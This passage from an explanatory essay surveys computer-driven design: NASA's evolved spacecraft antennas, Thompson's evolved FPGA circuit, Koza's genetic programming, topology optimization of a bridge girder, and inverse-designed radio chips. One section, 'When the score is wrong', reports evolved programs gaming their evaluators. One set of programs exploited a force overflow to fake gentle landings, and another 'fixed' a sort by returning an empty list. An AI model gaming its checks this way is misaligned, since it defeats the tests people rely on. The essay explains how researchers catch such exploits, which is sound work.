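While ST5-3-10 was going through its flight tests, the mission changed launch vehicle and moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work within 40 degrees of its axis, with a gain of at least -5 dBic. No antenna in the two design spaces, including ST5-3-10, could do this. In a symmetrical four-armed monopole, the signals from the arms cancel directly above the antenna, which leaves a blind spot in the middle of the new zone however the arms bend.

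The engineers saw this and changed the encoding to a single arm. They also dropped branching, because they had found it hard to build forked arms precisely enough. Because the satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions per minute, the engineers replaced the count of weak directions with a penalty for gain that varied around the circle. They also gave each angle from the axis its own target and weight. The program then evolved the antenna that flew, ST5-33-142-7. NASA Tech Briefs (2010) reports that the team had built and tested two new prototypes within a month of the change.

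This is the project's strongest practical result. A contractor who had spent five person-months on a helix would have struggled to start again in four weeks. But people made the biggest structural change, from four arms to one, because they understood why the old structure had to fail. The program had no way to make that change itself, and more computing time on the old encoding would have produced better four-armed antennas with the same blind spot.

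### The same method on a familiar shape

Linden and colleagues used a similar approach for a planned communications satellite, TDRS-C, which needed an array of 46 identical antennas. They chose a crossed-element Yagi, a row of metal crosses along an axis, related to the old rooftop television aerial. A list of numbers between 0 and 1 gave the height of the antenna and the size and spacing of the crosses. Each cross after the first had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the size of the one before.

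The search allowed for nearly 25 million simulations. About 150 evolutionary runs tested up to 50,000 designs each. The best antenna from each run became the starting point for a hill climb of up to 100,000 more tests, and the best 23 results went through another climb of the same length. Most of the final 23 came very close to the specification, and one exceeded it. The team tuned that one a little more in a more accurate simulator and built it, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The original plan called for two types of element, one that only received and one that also transmitted, but this design could serve as both.

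The result was a very good Yagi, but it was local refinement by any of the definitions given earlier, because the encoding could only describe Yagis. The unbranched algorithm for Space Technology 5 produced a much stranger antenna in runs of a few thousand tests, because its 12 numbers allowed the joints of a wire to be almost anywhere. The length of the runs had little to do with how odd the results looked.

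### Around the Moon

NASA used evolved antennas again on the Lunar Atmosphere and Dust Environment Explorer (LADEE), which orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014. *Comm for Small Sats* (Kuroda, Allard and colleagues, 2014) reports that all three of its antennas came from the same line of work. Two low-gain antennas together covered nearly all directions, and the third sent data at higher rates. The spacecraft had no other antennas, and before launch the mission's engineers listed these designs' lack of a flight record as an accepted risk.

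The antennas worked throughout the mission. In-flight tests showed that their gain patterns were slightly shifted from the predicted ones, but this made no practical difference because the link had plenty of signal to spare, partly because the mission mostly used 34-metre ground dishes instead of the planned 18-metre ones. The flight is therefore good evidence that evolved antennas are reliable, but weaker evidence that they outperform others. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015) claim in *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System* that the evolved antennas provided 65% more downlink coverage and cost 44% less than the conventional antennas NASA had considered. Those figures come from the evolved antennas' own designers, and the conventional antennas never flew.

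### How new the antennas were

Linden and colleagues claim that their algorithms went beyond variations on earlier antenna shapes and found completely new types of design, many with structures that an expert would be unlikely to produce. Whether tuning an earlier antenna could have produced such a design depends on the antenna. The contractor's was a quadrifilar helix, which an engineer describes by its height, diameter and number of turns. No choice of those numbers gives an irregular bent wire like the evolved antenna, so the evolved antenna is a new kind of design relative to the contractor's.

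The antenna that flew does not seem new in kind compared with the crooked-wire antennas of the 1990s. It was a single unbranched wire with bends in it, standing on a metal surface, and Altshuler and Linden had been evolving bent wires for about a decade. ST5-3-10, with its four forked arms, had a better claim to a new structure, but it did not fly. If search produced a new kind of antenna, it did so with the first crooked wires. Even then, a person thought of a chain of wires with free joints, and the algorithm found which bends worked. That was still a real contribution, because nobody knew how to work out the bends by theory.

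The evolved antennas work on the same principle as other wire antennas. They radiate because currents run along metal of the right length and shape, so they would fail Arthur's test for a radically novel technology. The closest they come to a new principle is that their bends alone produce circular polarization, without a phasing circuit.

The discontinuity formula can't be used to measure a jump in performance here, because it requires an earlier rate of progress and none is available here. The rise from 38% to 93% compares two antennas of the same date, built to different specifications, so it does not measure years of progress.

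Adoption of evolved antennas has been modest. NASA engineers developed a version for a solar observatory, the Interface Region Imaging Spectrograph, which launched in 2013, and by 2014 Carnegie Mellon University and the company X-5 Systems were working to commercialize the method. But Space Technology 5 and both later missions drew on the same research programme, so the method's users have mostly been its inventors. Research continues and now includes flat antennas. In one current form, an evolutionary algorithm assembles a layout from elliptical metal patches and gaps, which can make a huge variety of shapes, and a local optimizer then fine-tunes the dimensions. Its developers still present it as an alternative to the normal practice of picking a familiar layout and adjusting it by hand.

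## Evolved circuits and programs

The Space Technology 5 team could evolve antennas in a simulator because the simulator predicts the behaviour of bent wires well. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved electronic circuits without a simulator. He used an ordinary algorithm, but loaded every candidate onto a real chip and scored what the chip did. The search could therefore use any physical effect in the silicon, including effects that circuit designers normally try to suppress, and it produced an unusual circuit.

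### A chip that tells two tones apart

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in memory. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, described each circuit.

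The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones (1 and 10 kilohertz) and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the waves, but Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought the task could not be done this way. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to time.

The population was 50 random strings. For each one, a computer configured the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and measured the output. Apart from some scaling, the score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

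Thompson needed several attempts to get that score right. An early version recorded only whether the output was a logical 0 or 1, so it did not reward small improvements, and those runs failed. Another problem was that a plain wire from input to output could score slightly above zero because of a quirk in the measurement, and the search then never improved on it. Thompson calibrated the final version so that a wire scored zero.

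The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 650, its output stayed high for the low tone, with occasional drops, but still copied the high one. The last visible errors disappeared at around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run soon after generation 5,000. At five seconds a test, the run took two to three weeks.

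Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they acted through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis showed that these cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and that changing the delays on those paths in a simulation causes similar errors.

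### Why a simulator would have missed it

In a simulator of ideal logic gates, every signal is 0 or 1, and a gate's output depends only on its inputs, perhaps after a short delay. This circuit cannot work under those rules. While the input is high, all its loops settle within about 20 nanoseconds and then stop changing. The input stays high for 50 microseconds with one tone and 500 with the other, so an ideal version of the circuit would be in the same state after either pulse, and its later behavior could not depend on which pulse it had received.

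On the real chip, the output reaches the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, so some physical trace of the pulse's length must remain in the silicon. The trace may be charge on a stray capacitance, but the engineers who looked for it could not identify it. The circuit failed both in a simulation that included delays and stray capacitances and when they rebuilt it from separate components. A search in a simulator would have rejected this circuit, though it might have found some other tone detector.

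The circuit's dependence on physical details also made it fragile. When Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range that had occurred during the run, but at 43°C and 23.5°C the output flickered briefly to the wrong value. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson's measurements suggest a less abrupt failure.

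Thompson's score measured only how well a circuit worked on one patch of silicon in one room. The proposed remedy was to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the evolved circuits could not rely on the peculiarities of one chip.

### Growing a circuit from a wire

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, also used a simulator but represented designs differently. His method, *genetic programming*, is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs, usually written as trees of commands that can grow or shrink. He and his colleagues applied it to analog circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages. Engineers had automated parts of digital design by then, but analog design still depended on a few experts.

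In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues evolve programs that are trees of instructions for building a circuit. The instructions are applied to an *embryo*, a simple circuit with a signal source, a few fixed parts, an output, and at least one wire that the program may change. One command turns a wire into a capacitor, whose size is set by a small arithmetic expression attached to the command. Others duplicate a component in series or in parallel, add a connection to ground, or connect distant parts of the circuit. When every branch of the tree has finished, a simulator calculates how the circuit behaves, and the score measures how far that behavior is from the target. Recombination swaps branches of the same type between two trees, so every child is still a valid set of instructions.

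One target was a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. In one run, the best random circuit had a single capacitor to ground, which filters a little. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with an inductor in line and a capacitor to ground, a design George Campbell had patented in 1917. Even a short ladder filters somewhat, so selection can favor the structure before it is complete, unlike in a deceptive problem.

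### Rediscovery and invention

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results from many research groups that Koza considers a match for human work. Of these, 29 infringe an earlier patent or do the same job as a previously patented device, and two others are new enough to patent.

The 29 rediscoveries show that a search can reach designs that once took an inventor, without a copy to work from. *Routine Duplication of Post-2000 Patented Inventions by Means of Genetic Programming* (Streeter, Keane and Koza, 2002) suggests that a program which duplicates a patented design passes a patent-office version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. But rediscovery leaves out part of the inventor's job. The project in *Routine automated synthesis of five patented analog circuits using genetic programming* (Koza, Keane and Streeter,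 2004) began with browsing patents, and researchers who start from a patent already know that the problem is worth solving and that a solution exists. Somebody also has to recognize a new invention. In MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001), Koza was asked when his programs would invent something new, and he replied, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it." He said an expert would have to evaluate tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out.

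Many of the rediscoveries were not copies. Koza describes six circuits and six lens systems evolved to match patented ones, and only one in each set infringed its patent. Some of the others used the patent's principle in a different arrangement, and some did not resemble the patented design. Infringement was more common on another list from Koza's group, where 11 of 21 patent-related results infringed. Infringement also depends on how a patent's claims are worded, so an unoriginal design can avoid it.

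Both patentable inventions involved controllers, devices like a thermostat or cruise control that keep a system at its target. One was a better set of rules for tuning the standard industrial type, whose output depends on the current error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. The other was a group of controllers with different structures that outperformed the standard type when it was tuned with either of two widely used sets of rules. They came from runs that lasted 29 days on 1,000 computers.

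Koza's term for all 76 results is "human-competitive". The Humies, annual awards for such results, used the same definition when they began in 2004, the year the Space Technology 5 antenna won gold. Under the original Humies rules, a result had to meet one of eight criteria, and it was enough to match something patented in the past or something that had counted as an achievement when it was first discovered. The organizers cut the list to four in 2026. According to the Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027, a result must now do at least one of the following:

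- "qualify today as a patentable new invention"
- appear in a peer-reviewed journal as a new scientific result in its own right
- beat the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty
- win a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote

Matching an old patent no longer qualifies, so the 29 rediscoveries would need some other ground for entry.

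### When the score is wrong

Lehman and colleagues collected stories in which evolution surprised the people running it. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. Programs scored higher the less stress they put on the aircraft and pilot. Some programs got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the value for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a gentle landing.

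In another case the fault lay in the tests, not the simulator. GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. A third project evolved a lens system that beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two. It met every written requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

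Some suspicious results are correct. Babak Hodjat's system evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards a chosen input, and used fewer rules than the experimenters thought possible. The experimenters expected to find a bug, but they tested every possible case and the rules got them all right. The rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

Researchers can tell a discovery from a scoring error by checking the design with a test that does not share the evaluator's faults. Comparing the sorted list with the original would have exposed the empty list, and a look at the drawing is enough to rule out the lens. Hodjat's rules passed an exhaustive check, but they might fail in software that evaluates rules in a different order, much as Thompson's circuit performed worse on other silicon. Both designs did what their evaluators measured, but whether they are useful depends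 on where they need to work.

These stories do not show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call "greatest hits". They think the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between the intended goal and the measured one, but this is a judgement from experience, and they suggest a survey. Ordinary papers underreport surprises, because researchers usually describe the final experiment and leave out the exploits they fixed along the way. Koza's list counts successes but not attempts, so it does not give a success rate either. Koza, Bennett and colleagues provide better evidence. They evolved eight analog circuits and got a satisfactory design on the first or second run each time.

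### How new the circuits were

Thompson's circuit is the strongest candidate so far for a new kind of design. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or with a resistor and capacitor, and no adjustment to either design would produce 32 logic cells connected in unclocked loops. Whether the circuit also passes Arthur's test for a new principle depends on what the unidentified effect is. If it is stray capacitance, the circuit times its input much as an ordinary resistor and capacitor do, though in a place where no engineer would have put them.

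The run started with a single capacitor and arrived at a ladder filter, a structure engineers already knew. The controllers show that a patent is a poor guide to whether a design is a new kind. The better tuning rules only refine the settings of a familiar controller, but the controllers with different structures are new in kind. As with the antennas, there is no earlier trend to measure a jump against.

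About 25 years after Thompson's paper, Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reported that people were still working on evolvable hardware but that it had apparently not found a mainstream application. One reason is that evolved circuits are fragile. A manufacturer needs a design that works on every chip it sells, and a search will only produce one if it scores designs across the whole range of conditions.

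Size is another obstacle. Thompson's encoding would need about 74,000 bits to describe the full chip, and a more complex task would probably also need longer tests. Evolved programs also tend to fill up with code that does nothing, a problem known as *bloat*. The useless code protects a program's offspring from harmful mutations, so selection favours it, but it slows every test and means fewer mutations have any effect. Koza expected faster computers to bring more and better results. His group's machines became about 13,900 times faster between the late 1980s and 2002, while its results went from toy problems to the two patentable inventions. The group's methods also changed over those years, so faster hardware cannot explain all of the improvement.

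The evolved circuit must then be verified. Engineers divide a design into parts that they can understand separately, and they restrict how the parts interact. Thompson points out that evolution doesn't need to do either, which lets it reach designs that engineers would not, but also means that the usual methods of checking may fail. Analysis eventually showed that the tone detector was unlikely to drift into a faulty state over time, because each high pulse resets its logic, but this took a good deal of laboratory work even though the circuit had only 32 cells.

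Koza's circuits are easier to read because they consist of standard components, but somebody still has to write down everything a good circuit must do. Koza, Jones and colleagues needed a score with 16 parts, measured in five test set-ups, for a single amplifier (*Towards Industrial Strength Automated Design of Analog Electrical Circuits*, 2004). A human designer has to meet the same requirements, but will usually respect the obvious ones even if they aren't written down.

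## Topology optimization

Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi introduced topology optimization in 1988. It works out where in a given space material should go and where the holes should be. The searches for antennas and circuits used only a score from each test. When the task is to make a part stiff, a simulation can also calculate, with almost no extra computation, how much each small piece of material contributes to the stiffness. Topology optimization uses this information to decide where to add and remove material. Although each round changes the design only slightly, the finished part often has a different structure from the one it replaces.

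### From grey to solid

The most common version is the density method, or SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization), which Bendsøe proposed a year later. For the jet engine bracket it would work like this:

1. Divide the space that the bracket may occupy into small blocks, or elements. Mark the ones around the bolt holes as permanently solid, and set the loads and the total amount of metal.
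2. Give every element a density, ρ, between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Usually all of them start at the same value, so the first design is a uniform grey block.
3. Calculate each element's stiffness, *E*, from its density: *E* = *E*_void + ρ^*p* (*E*_solid − *E*_void).
4. Simulate how the block deforms, and calculate its *compliance*, the work that the loads do as the part gives way. Lower compliance means a stiffer part.
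5. Calculate the gradient, which is how much the compliance would change if each element had slightly more metal.
6. Move metal from elements where it does little to elements where it does more, and keep the total within the limit.
7. Blur the result by averaging each density with its neighbours'. Without this filter the program tends to produce checkerboards of solid and empty elements, which are stiff only in the simulation.
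8. Go back to step 3. When the design hardly changes any more, round each density to 0 or 1.

*E*_solid is the stiffness of the metal. *E*_void is a tiny value, often a millionth of *E*_solid, that keeps the equations solvable where there is no metal. The exponent *p* is the penalty. At *p* = 3, an element with a density of 0.5 uses half the metal of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness. Two such elements side by side are a quarter as stiff as one solid element next to an empty one, though both pairs use the same amount of metal. Grey elements therefore provide little stiffness for the metal they use, and most of them disappear as the search goes on.

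The penalty also creates local optima. At *p* = 1, stiffness is proportional to density and every local optimum of the stiffness problem is also a global one, but the solution has large areas of intermediate density that nobody can manufacture. At *p* = 3, a trace of metal in a hole adds almost no stiffness, so the gradient there is zero and a strut that has vanished cannot grow back. Many programs therefore start at *p* = 1 and raise the penalty slowly, so that the main layout forms while metal can still appear anywhere.

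The grey designs, with densities between 0 and 1, provide the stepping stones that deceptive problems lack. A hole in a plate can open gradually as the densities in one region fall from 1 to 0, and the design can improve at every stage, even though an engineer would never build the intermediate designs.

### Gradients against evolution

How much the gradient helps depends on the problem. Sigmund (2011), in *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization*, measured this on a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. Half of the elements in a 24 by 12 grid had to be solid, which allows about 10^85 arrangements. Two other researchers had published results for the same beam from an evolutionary algorithm that used only each design's score. Sigmund ran a gradient method on the beam and rounded the densities at the end.

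| Method | Free elements | Compliance (lower is stiffer) | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method, then rounding | 288 | 64.18 | 60 |
| Evolutionary, with symmetry imposed | 144 | 64.25 | 15,730 |
| Evolutionary, without symmetry | 288 | 65.79 | 19,800 |

The evolutionary algorithm came within about 0.1% of the gradient method's result only when a person had halved the problem by imposing symmetry. Even then, it needed 262 times as many evaluations. Without the symmetry constraint it did worse, although the search space still included every symmetric design.

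Sigmund adds that the gradient method would have needed fewer simulations even with software that returns only a score. One can estimate the gradient by altering each element in turn and rerunning the simulation. That takes 289 simulations a round, or 17,340 in all, which is still fewer than the non-gradient method's 19,800. The difference grows on finer grids. Gradient methods typically need 50 to 1,000 evaluations, almost regardless of the number of elements, while the number of possible layouts increases exponentially.

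Sigmund has spent much of his career on gradient methods, and the comparison covers only one small problem. The problem is also easy, because extra material never makes a part less stiff, and Sigmund concedes that almost any rule of thumb solves such problems efficiently. The comparison still illustrates the no-free-lunch theorems well, because the gradient method does better by using knowledge about this kind of problem that the evolutionary algorithm does not use.

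Sigmund names several cases where gradients may fail:

- A mechanism that snaps between two positions can change its behaviour abruptly as the design varies, and at such a point there may be no gradient to follow.
- Some materials block a band of light or sound frequencies. The band can lie between different pairs of wave modes, and no continuous change of design leads from one pair to another. Sigmund and a colleague dealt with this by reducing the design to 16 variables, searching all the possibilities, and refining the best ones with gradients.
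- Arrangements of atoms can have a great many local optima that the usual filters do not smooth away.

Designing for car crashes is another difficult case. Guirguis, Aulig and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Black-box Topology Optimization*, defend evolutionary search for such problems, but they point out that one crash simulation can take hours or days on several machines, so even a few hundred may be too many for a company. Evolutionary search is therefore most needed where each evaluation takes the most computing time. One remedy they review is to encode the design in fewer numbers. A cube with 100 elements along each side has a million densities, but a few hundred numbers can describe a set of movable bars or a smooth surface in the same cube. The smaller encoding also rules out some designs, so somebody has to guess which shapes can safely be left out.

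### Michell's frames

For a few simple loads, engineers can compare the search's design with a theoretical optimum. In 1904 the Australian engineer A. G. M. Michell worked out what a frame must look like to carry a load with the least material. Its members follow the directions of greatest tension and compression, so they tend to form curved fans that cross at right angles. Ninety years later, other researchers published exact layouts of this kind for a cantilever.

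Sigmund ran the cantilever again on finer grids. With 200 by 100 elements and the same amount of blurring, the program took 42 rounds to return the simple layout it had found before, with smooth edges and a compliance of 62.58. With 400 by 200 elements, much less blurring and a gradual rise in the penalty, it took 779 rounds to return a more intricate frame, which resembles the theoretical one and has a compliance of 60.84.

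Nobody had put Michell's layout into the program, so this was a rediscovery, like Koza's ladder filter. It suggests that small steps can lead close to the best possible design, at least for this load. The resemblance doesn't prove that the design is optimal, and Sigmund advises researchers to write "optimized" instead of "optimal" unless they have a proof. The intricate frame was only about 3% stiffer than the simple one, so most of the stiffness came from the basic layout. In theory, adding finer detail always improves the design, so no grid contains the best one and the engineer has to decide how thin a member may be.

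### A lighter bridge girder

The girder of a suspension bridge, the long hollow box that carries the road, has kept much the same layout since the 1950s. Stiffeners run along the inside of its steel skin, and upright plates called diaphragms cross it every four or five metres. Loads take a zigzag path from the road to the hangers, the cables that hold the girder up. The bridge's own weight becomes critical in very long bridges, and would be more than 90% of the load for the spans beyond three kilometres that Norway, Italy and Indonesia have planned.

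In *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis* (2020), Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues redesigned the girder of the Osman Gazi Bridge in Turkey, which opened in 2016. They fixed the outer shape, the road surface and the points where the hangers attach, and let SIMP put steel anywhere else. The program designed a quarter of one 25-metre section and copied it to the rest of the model.

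The girder was difficult to model in enough detail because it is 30 metres wide, but its thinnest plates are 6 millimetres thick and steel fills only 1.3% of its volume. The model needed 2.1 billion elements. In each of 400 rounds, the computer solved ten systems of equations, each with about 6.3 billion unknowns, and the whole run took up to 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores. An element could still be 17 millimetres long, nearly three times the thickness of the thinnest plate, so the team let the program fill 3% of the volume with steel to compensate. They wanted to see what a good layout might look like and did not expect a finished design.

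The result had curved panels and trusses that carried the loads directly towards the hangers, and no straight diaphragms. The design was far too complicated to build, so the engineers drew several simplified versions by eye, tested them, and kept the best. That version has six diaphragms per section, compared with five in the old girder. Four of the six curve towards the hangers, and extra panels run lengthwise where the hangers attach. The team then tuned the thickness of the plates with ordinary software.

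| Girder | Weight saved, compared with the conventional girder |
|---|---|
| Conventional layout, tuned | at most 13.8% |
| New layout, not tuned | 12.7% |
| New layout, with tuned plates | 28.4% |

The new layout alone saved slightly less weight than tuning the old one. Tuning the new layout then removed 18% of the remaining weight, which was more than half of the total saving. A lighter girder needs lighter cables, towers and foundations, so Baandrup and colleagues estimate that the whole bridge would use 13,000 fewer tonnes of steel and 19,000 fewer cubic metres of concrete.

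These percentages are uncertain. The simplified girder was 12.7% stiffer than the conventional one for the same amount of steel, and the team treated that as a 12.7% saving in weight. The comparison with the tuned conventional girder may also be uneven. The 13.8% comes from an earlier project, and *Parametric Optimization of Orthotropic Girders in a Cable-Supported Bridge* describes savings of 6 to 14% from a method that can enforce limits on fatigue stress, deformation and buckling. Baandrup and colleagues treat 13.8% as a ceiling for the old layout because the earlier model was more detailed. But their own tuning maximized only stiffness, with a minimum plate thickness of 4 millimetres. Under the earlier method's limits, the new girder might have saved less than 28.4%.

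The team left fatigue, buckling, vibration, construction cost and a full check of all load cases for later studies. They expect fatigue to be no worse than before, since the highest stresses hardly changed, and they doubt that the other studies would alter their conclusions. Buckling seems the most serious gap, because the tuning thinned all the lengthwise stiffeners to the 4-millimetre minimum, and thin plates buckle more easily. Wind matters too, because a much lighter girder will respond to it differently.

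### Small steps and a new structure

Baandrup and colleagues anticipate the objection that putting six plates in a box doesn't require a supercomputer. In hindsight, a desktop program could have tuned a few numbers for the position and curve of each plate, but nobody knew beforehand that those were the numbers to vary. An engineer who adjusted the thickness of five straight plates would never have arrived at six plates, four of them curved. The simplified girder is therefore a new kind of design by the first test, relative to the conventional one. It also has a new structure, though not a new principle in Arthur's sense, because it is still a steel box that hangs from cables.

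The search got there using only small steps. Small steps led to the wrong peak in the ten-bit problem, but SIMP's encoding lets them lead further. A program that adjusts plate thicknesses ends with a better set of plates, while one that adjusts billions of densities can end with curved panels, because the densities can describe them and the grey designs connect them to the starting point. SIMP also usually starts from a uniform block, so it doesn't have to escape the basin of attraction around the old design.

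Topology optimization is still a local search, and Baandrup and colleagues expect any gradient method to end in a local optimum on this problem. The program could only arrange one material inside a fixed outline under fixed loads, so it could not have produced a different cable arrangement or a narrower deck.

New structure does not guarantee a large gain. *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) describes an earlier use of the same method to design the inside of a full-size airliner wing, using 1.1 billion elements. The optimized wing had detail at every scale from tens of metres to millimetres and closely resembled the bone in a bird's beak. The team estimated that it was 2 to 5% lighter than current wings, which would save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft each year. A 5% reduction would count as a substantial discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale only if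 wings had been getting lighter by less than half a percent a year. The girder, like the antennas and circuits, has no earlier trend to measure a jump against.

The girder may have gained more than the wing because aircraft designers have always had to minimize weight, while bridge designers kept a layout that was easy to manufacture. Two estimates on paper are too few to establish this.

### From the computer to the workshop

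Topology optimization passes the adoption test, but its most striking results do not. In 2011, Sigmund called it the preferred design tool of advanced car and aerospace companies. The girder, however, was a preliminary redesign of a bridge that had already been open for four years.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses topology optimization, not a genetic algorithm, as the core of its process for designing what it calls "evolved structures". NASA's slides *Evolved Structures* (2023) describe the steps: an engineer enters the loads and other requirements, the software fills a grid and optimizes it, a person reviews the results, and the chosen part is redrawn as an ordinary computer model. According to the slides, going from requirements to finished parts took less than two weeks, and the parts were two to four times lighter. NASA's *Generative Design* page also claims a tenfold cut in development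 time and cost. These are NASA's figures for its own technology, and the parts are brackets and benches for instruments, which usually get less design effort than a wing. Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts* reports that the parts have gone into balloon observatories, space weather monitors and space telescopes.

Builders use topology optimization much less. Winn (2026) writes in *Computer model could enable bridges and buildings that use less material* that it can cut the material in a structure by as much as 90% in some cases, but that the designs are hard to build on time and within budget. To address this, Josephine Carstensen's group at MIT developed a method for steel and timber frames that lets the user limit how many members meet at a joint and set a minimum member size. The carbon savings changed significantly with these limits, so a saving calculated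 without them is a poor guide to what a real building would save.

Another obstacle is that engineers are wary of strange-looking designs and usually see the result only when the run is over. Winn's *New AI "copilot" helps engineers design better structures* (2026) describes a program from the same group that pauses during the search and asks the engineer about regions that may cause trouble. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports one demonstration in which this method raised the load at which a structure would buckle by 39% and added 15 seconds to the design time. The ordinary search had ignored buckling because its score measured only stiffness, so the engineer was in effect correcting for what the score left out.

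Large-scale topology optimization now needs much less hardware. *Sliced Tensor Operators for Large-Scale Topology Optimization* (2026) reports optimizing a cantilever with 128 million elements for 50 rounds on a single graphics processor. The cantilever had about a sixteenth as many elements as the girder model, which needed a supercomputer.

Other researchers want to skip the search. In *Optimize Any Topology* (2025), Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, on 2.2 million structures that conventional software had optimized. Given the loads, supports and amount of material, the model produces a flat layout in under a second, but it handles only stiffness problems. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge such models by how closely they match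 SIMP's results. Their main attraction is therefore speed, and there is little reason to expect them to produce structures that SIMP could not have found.

The diffusion model's speed advantage is also smaller than it first appeared. The published timings imply that the model is 134 times as fast as SIMP on a grid of 256 by 256 elements. In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) ran both released programs on one workstation and found a factor of 79. Using an efficient version of SIMP reduced the factor to 19, and stopping SIMP as soon as its design was as stiff as the model's, with no more material than allowed, reduced it to 3.5. The last comparison favors SIMP, because a user would not know when to stop, and because SIMP failed to produce a match within 150 rounds on two of the five problems. A second learned method,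 which uses a neural network to represent the design, took between 2 and 6.5 times as long as SIMP to reach the same stiffness on all six problems tested.

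## Computer-designed radio chips and physics experiments

Radio waves and light follow Maxwell's equations, so a computer can calculate quite accurately how a given pattern of metal or glass will affect them. In *inverse design*, an engineer specifies the desired response and a program searches for a layout that produces it. Topology optimization does this for stiff structures. The same approach has produced very unusual layouts for radio chips, optical chips and physics experiments, and people have explained only some of them.

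### From response to layout

Radio engineers describe a component by its *scattering parameters*, which record how much of a signal bounces back at each connection and how much comes out at the others, frequency by frequency. If *y* is the list of wanted values and *E*(*x*) is what a simulator calculates for layout *x*, the search tries to minimize the mismatch:

mismatch(*x*) = ½ ‖*y* − *E*(*x*)‖²

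The double bars and the small 2 mean that the program squares each difference and adds up the results.

As with antennas, engineers traditionally tune a template, a familiar layout with a few adjustable dimensions. Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) point out in *K-TRAIL* that this approach can miss unconventional layouts. Inverse design often divides the area into pixels instead, each either metal or empty. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows about 10^120 layouts. Simulating one layout properly is slow, and many commercial simulators do not give users what they need to calculate a gradient.

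One remedy is to train a neural network on simulated layouts until it can predict a new layout's response almost instantly. But adding a single pixel of metal can change the response substantially, and neural networks tend to smooth over such sudden changes. The search may then settle on a layout that works only in the network's predictions, much as Feldt's aircraft brakes were gentle only in their simulator.

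Saha and colleagues therefore use the full simulator throughout the search. A diffusion model proposes a group of layouts, the simulator calculates their responses, and the program checks which differences in layout go with which differences in response. It uses these correlations in place of a gradient to move the group towards the target. In their tests, this improved the match to the target and found structurally different layouts that met the same requirements.

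### An amplifier from Princeton

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University used a learned simulator to design part of a power amplifier, the circuit that boosts a signal before transmission, and then built the result. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes the simulator, a neural network that predicts the scattering parameters of any flat metal pattern on a chip. The group used it to design the output matching network, which carries power from the transistors to the output with little reflection. This part had to work from 30 to 100 gigahertz, a very wide range, and the search returned a pattern that looks arbitrary.

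The finished amplifier worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Across that range, its maximum output varied from 47 to 89 milliwatts and its efficiency from 16% to 24.7%. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports Sengupta's claim that his own group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Engineers trade these qualities against one another, so a chip can offer the best combination without being the best on each.

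Sengupta says that the AI sometimes produces elements that don't work as intended and that people have to catch them, according to Electronics For You's *AI-driven design of advanced wireless chips*.

In later research, automated search covers more of the design. The Princeton group's *End-to-End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* uses reinforcement learning to choose the circuit and its component values, then inverse design to draw the metal structures. The early Princeton designs used one layer of metal, though a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Wireless Design Online (2026) reports that algorithms by a researcher named Chenna use several layers, and attributes much of the chips' smaller size and better performance to this.

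### Smaller parts for optical chips

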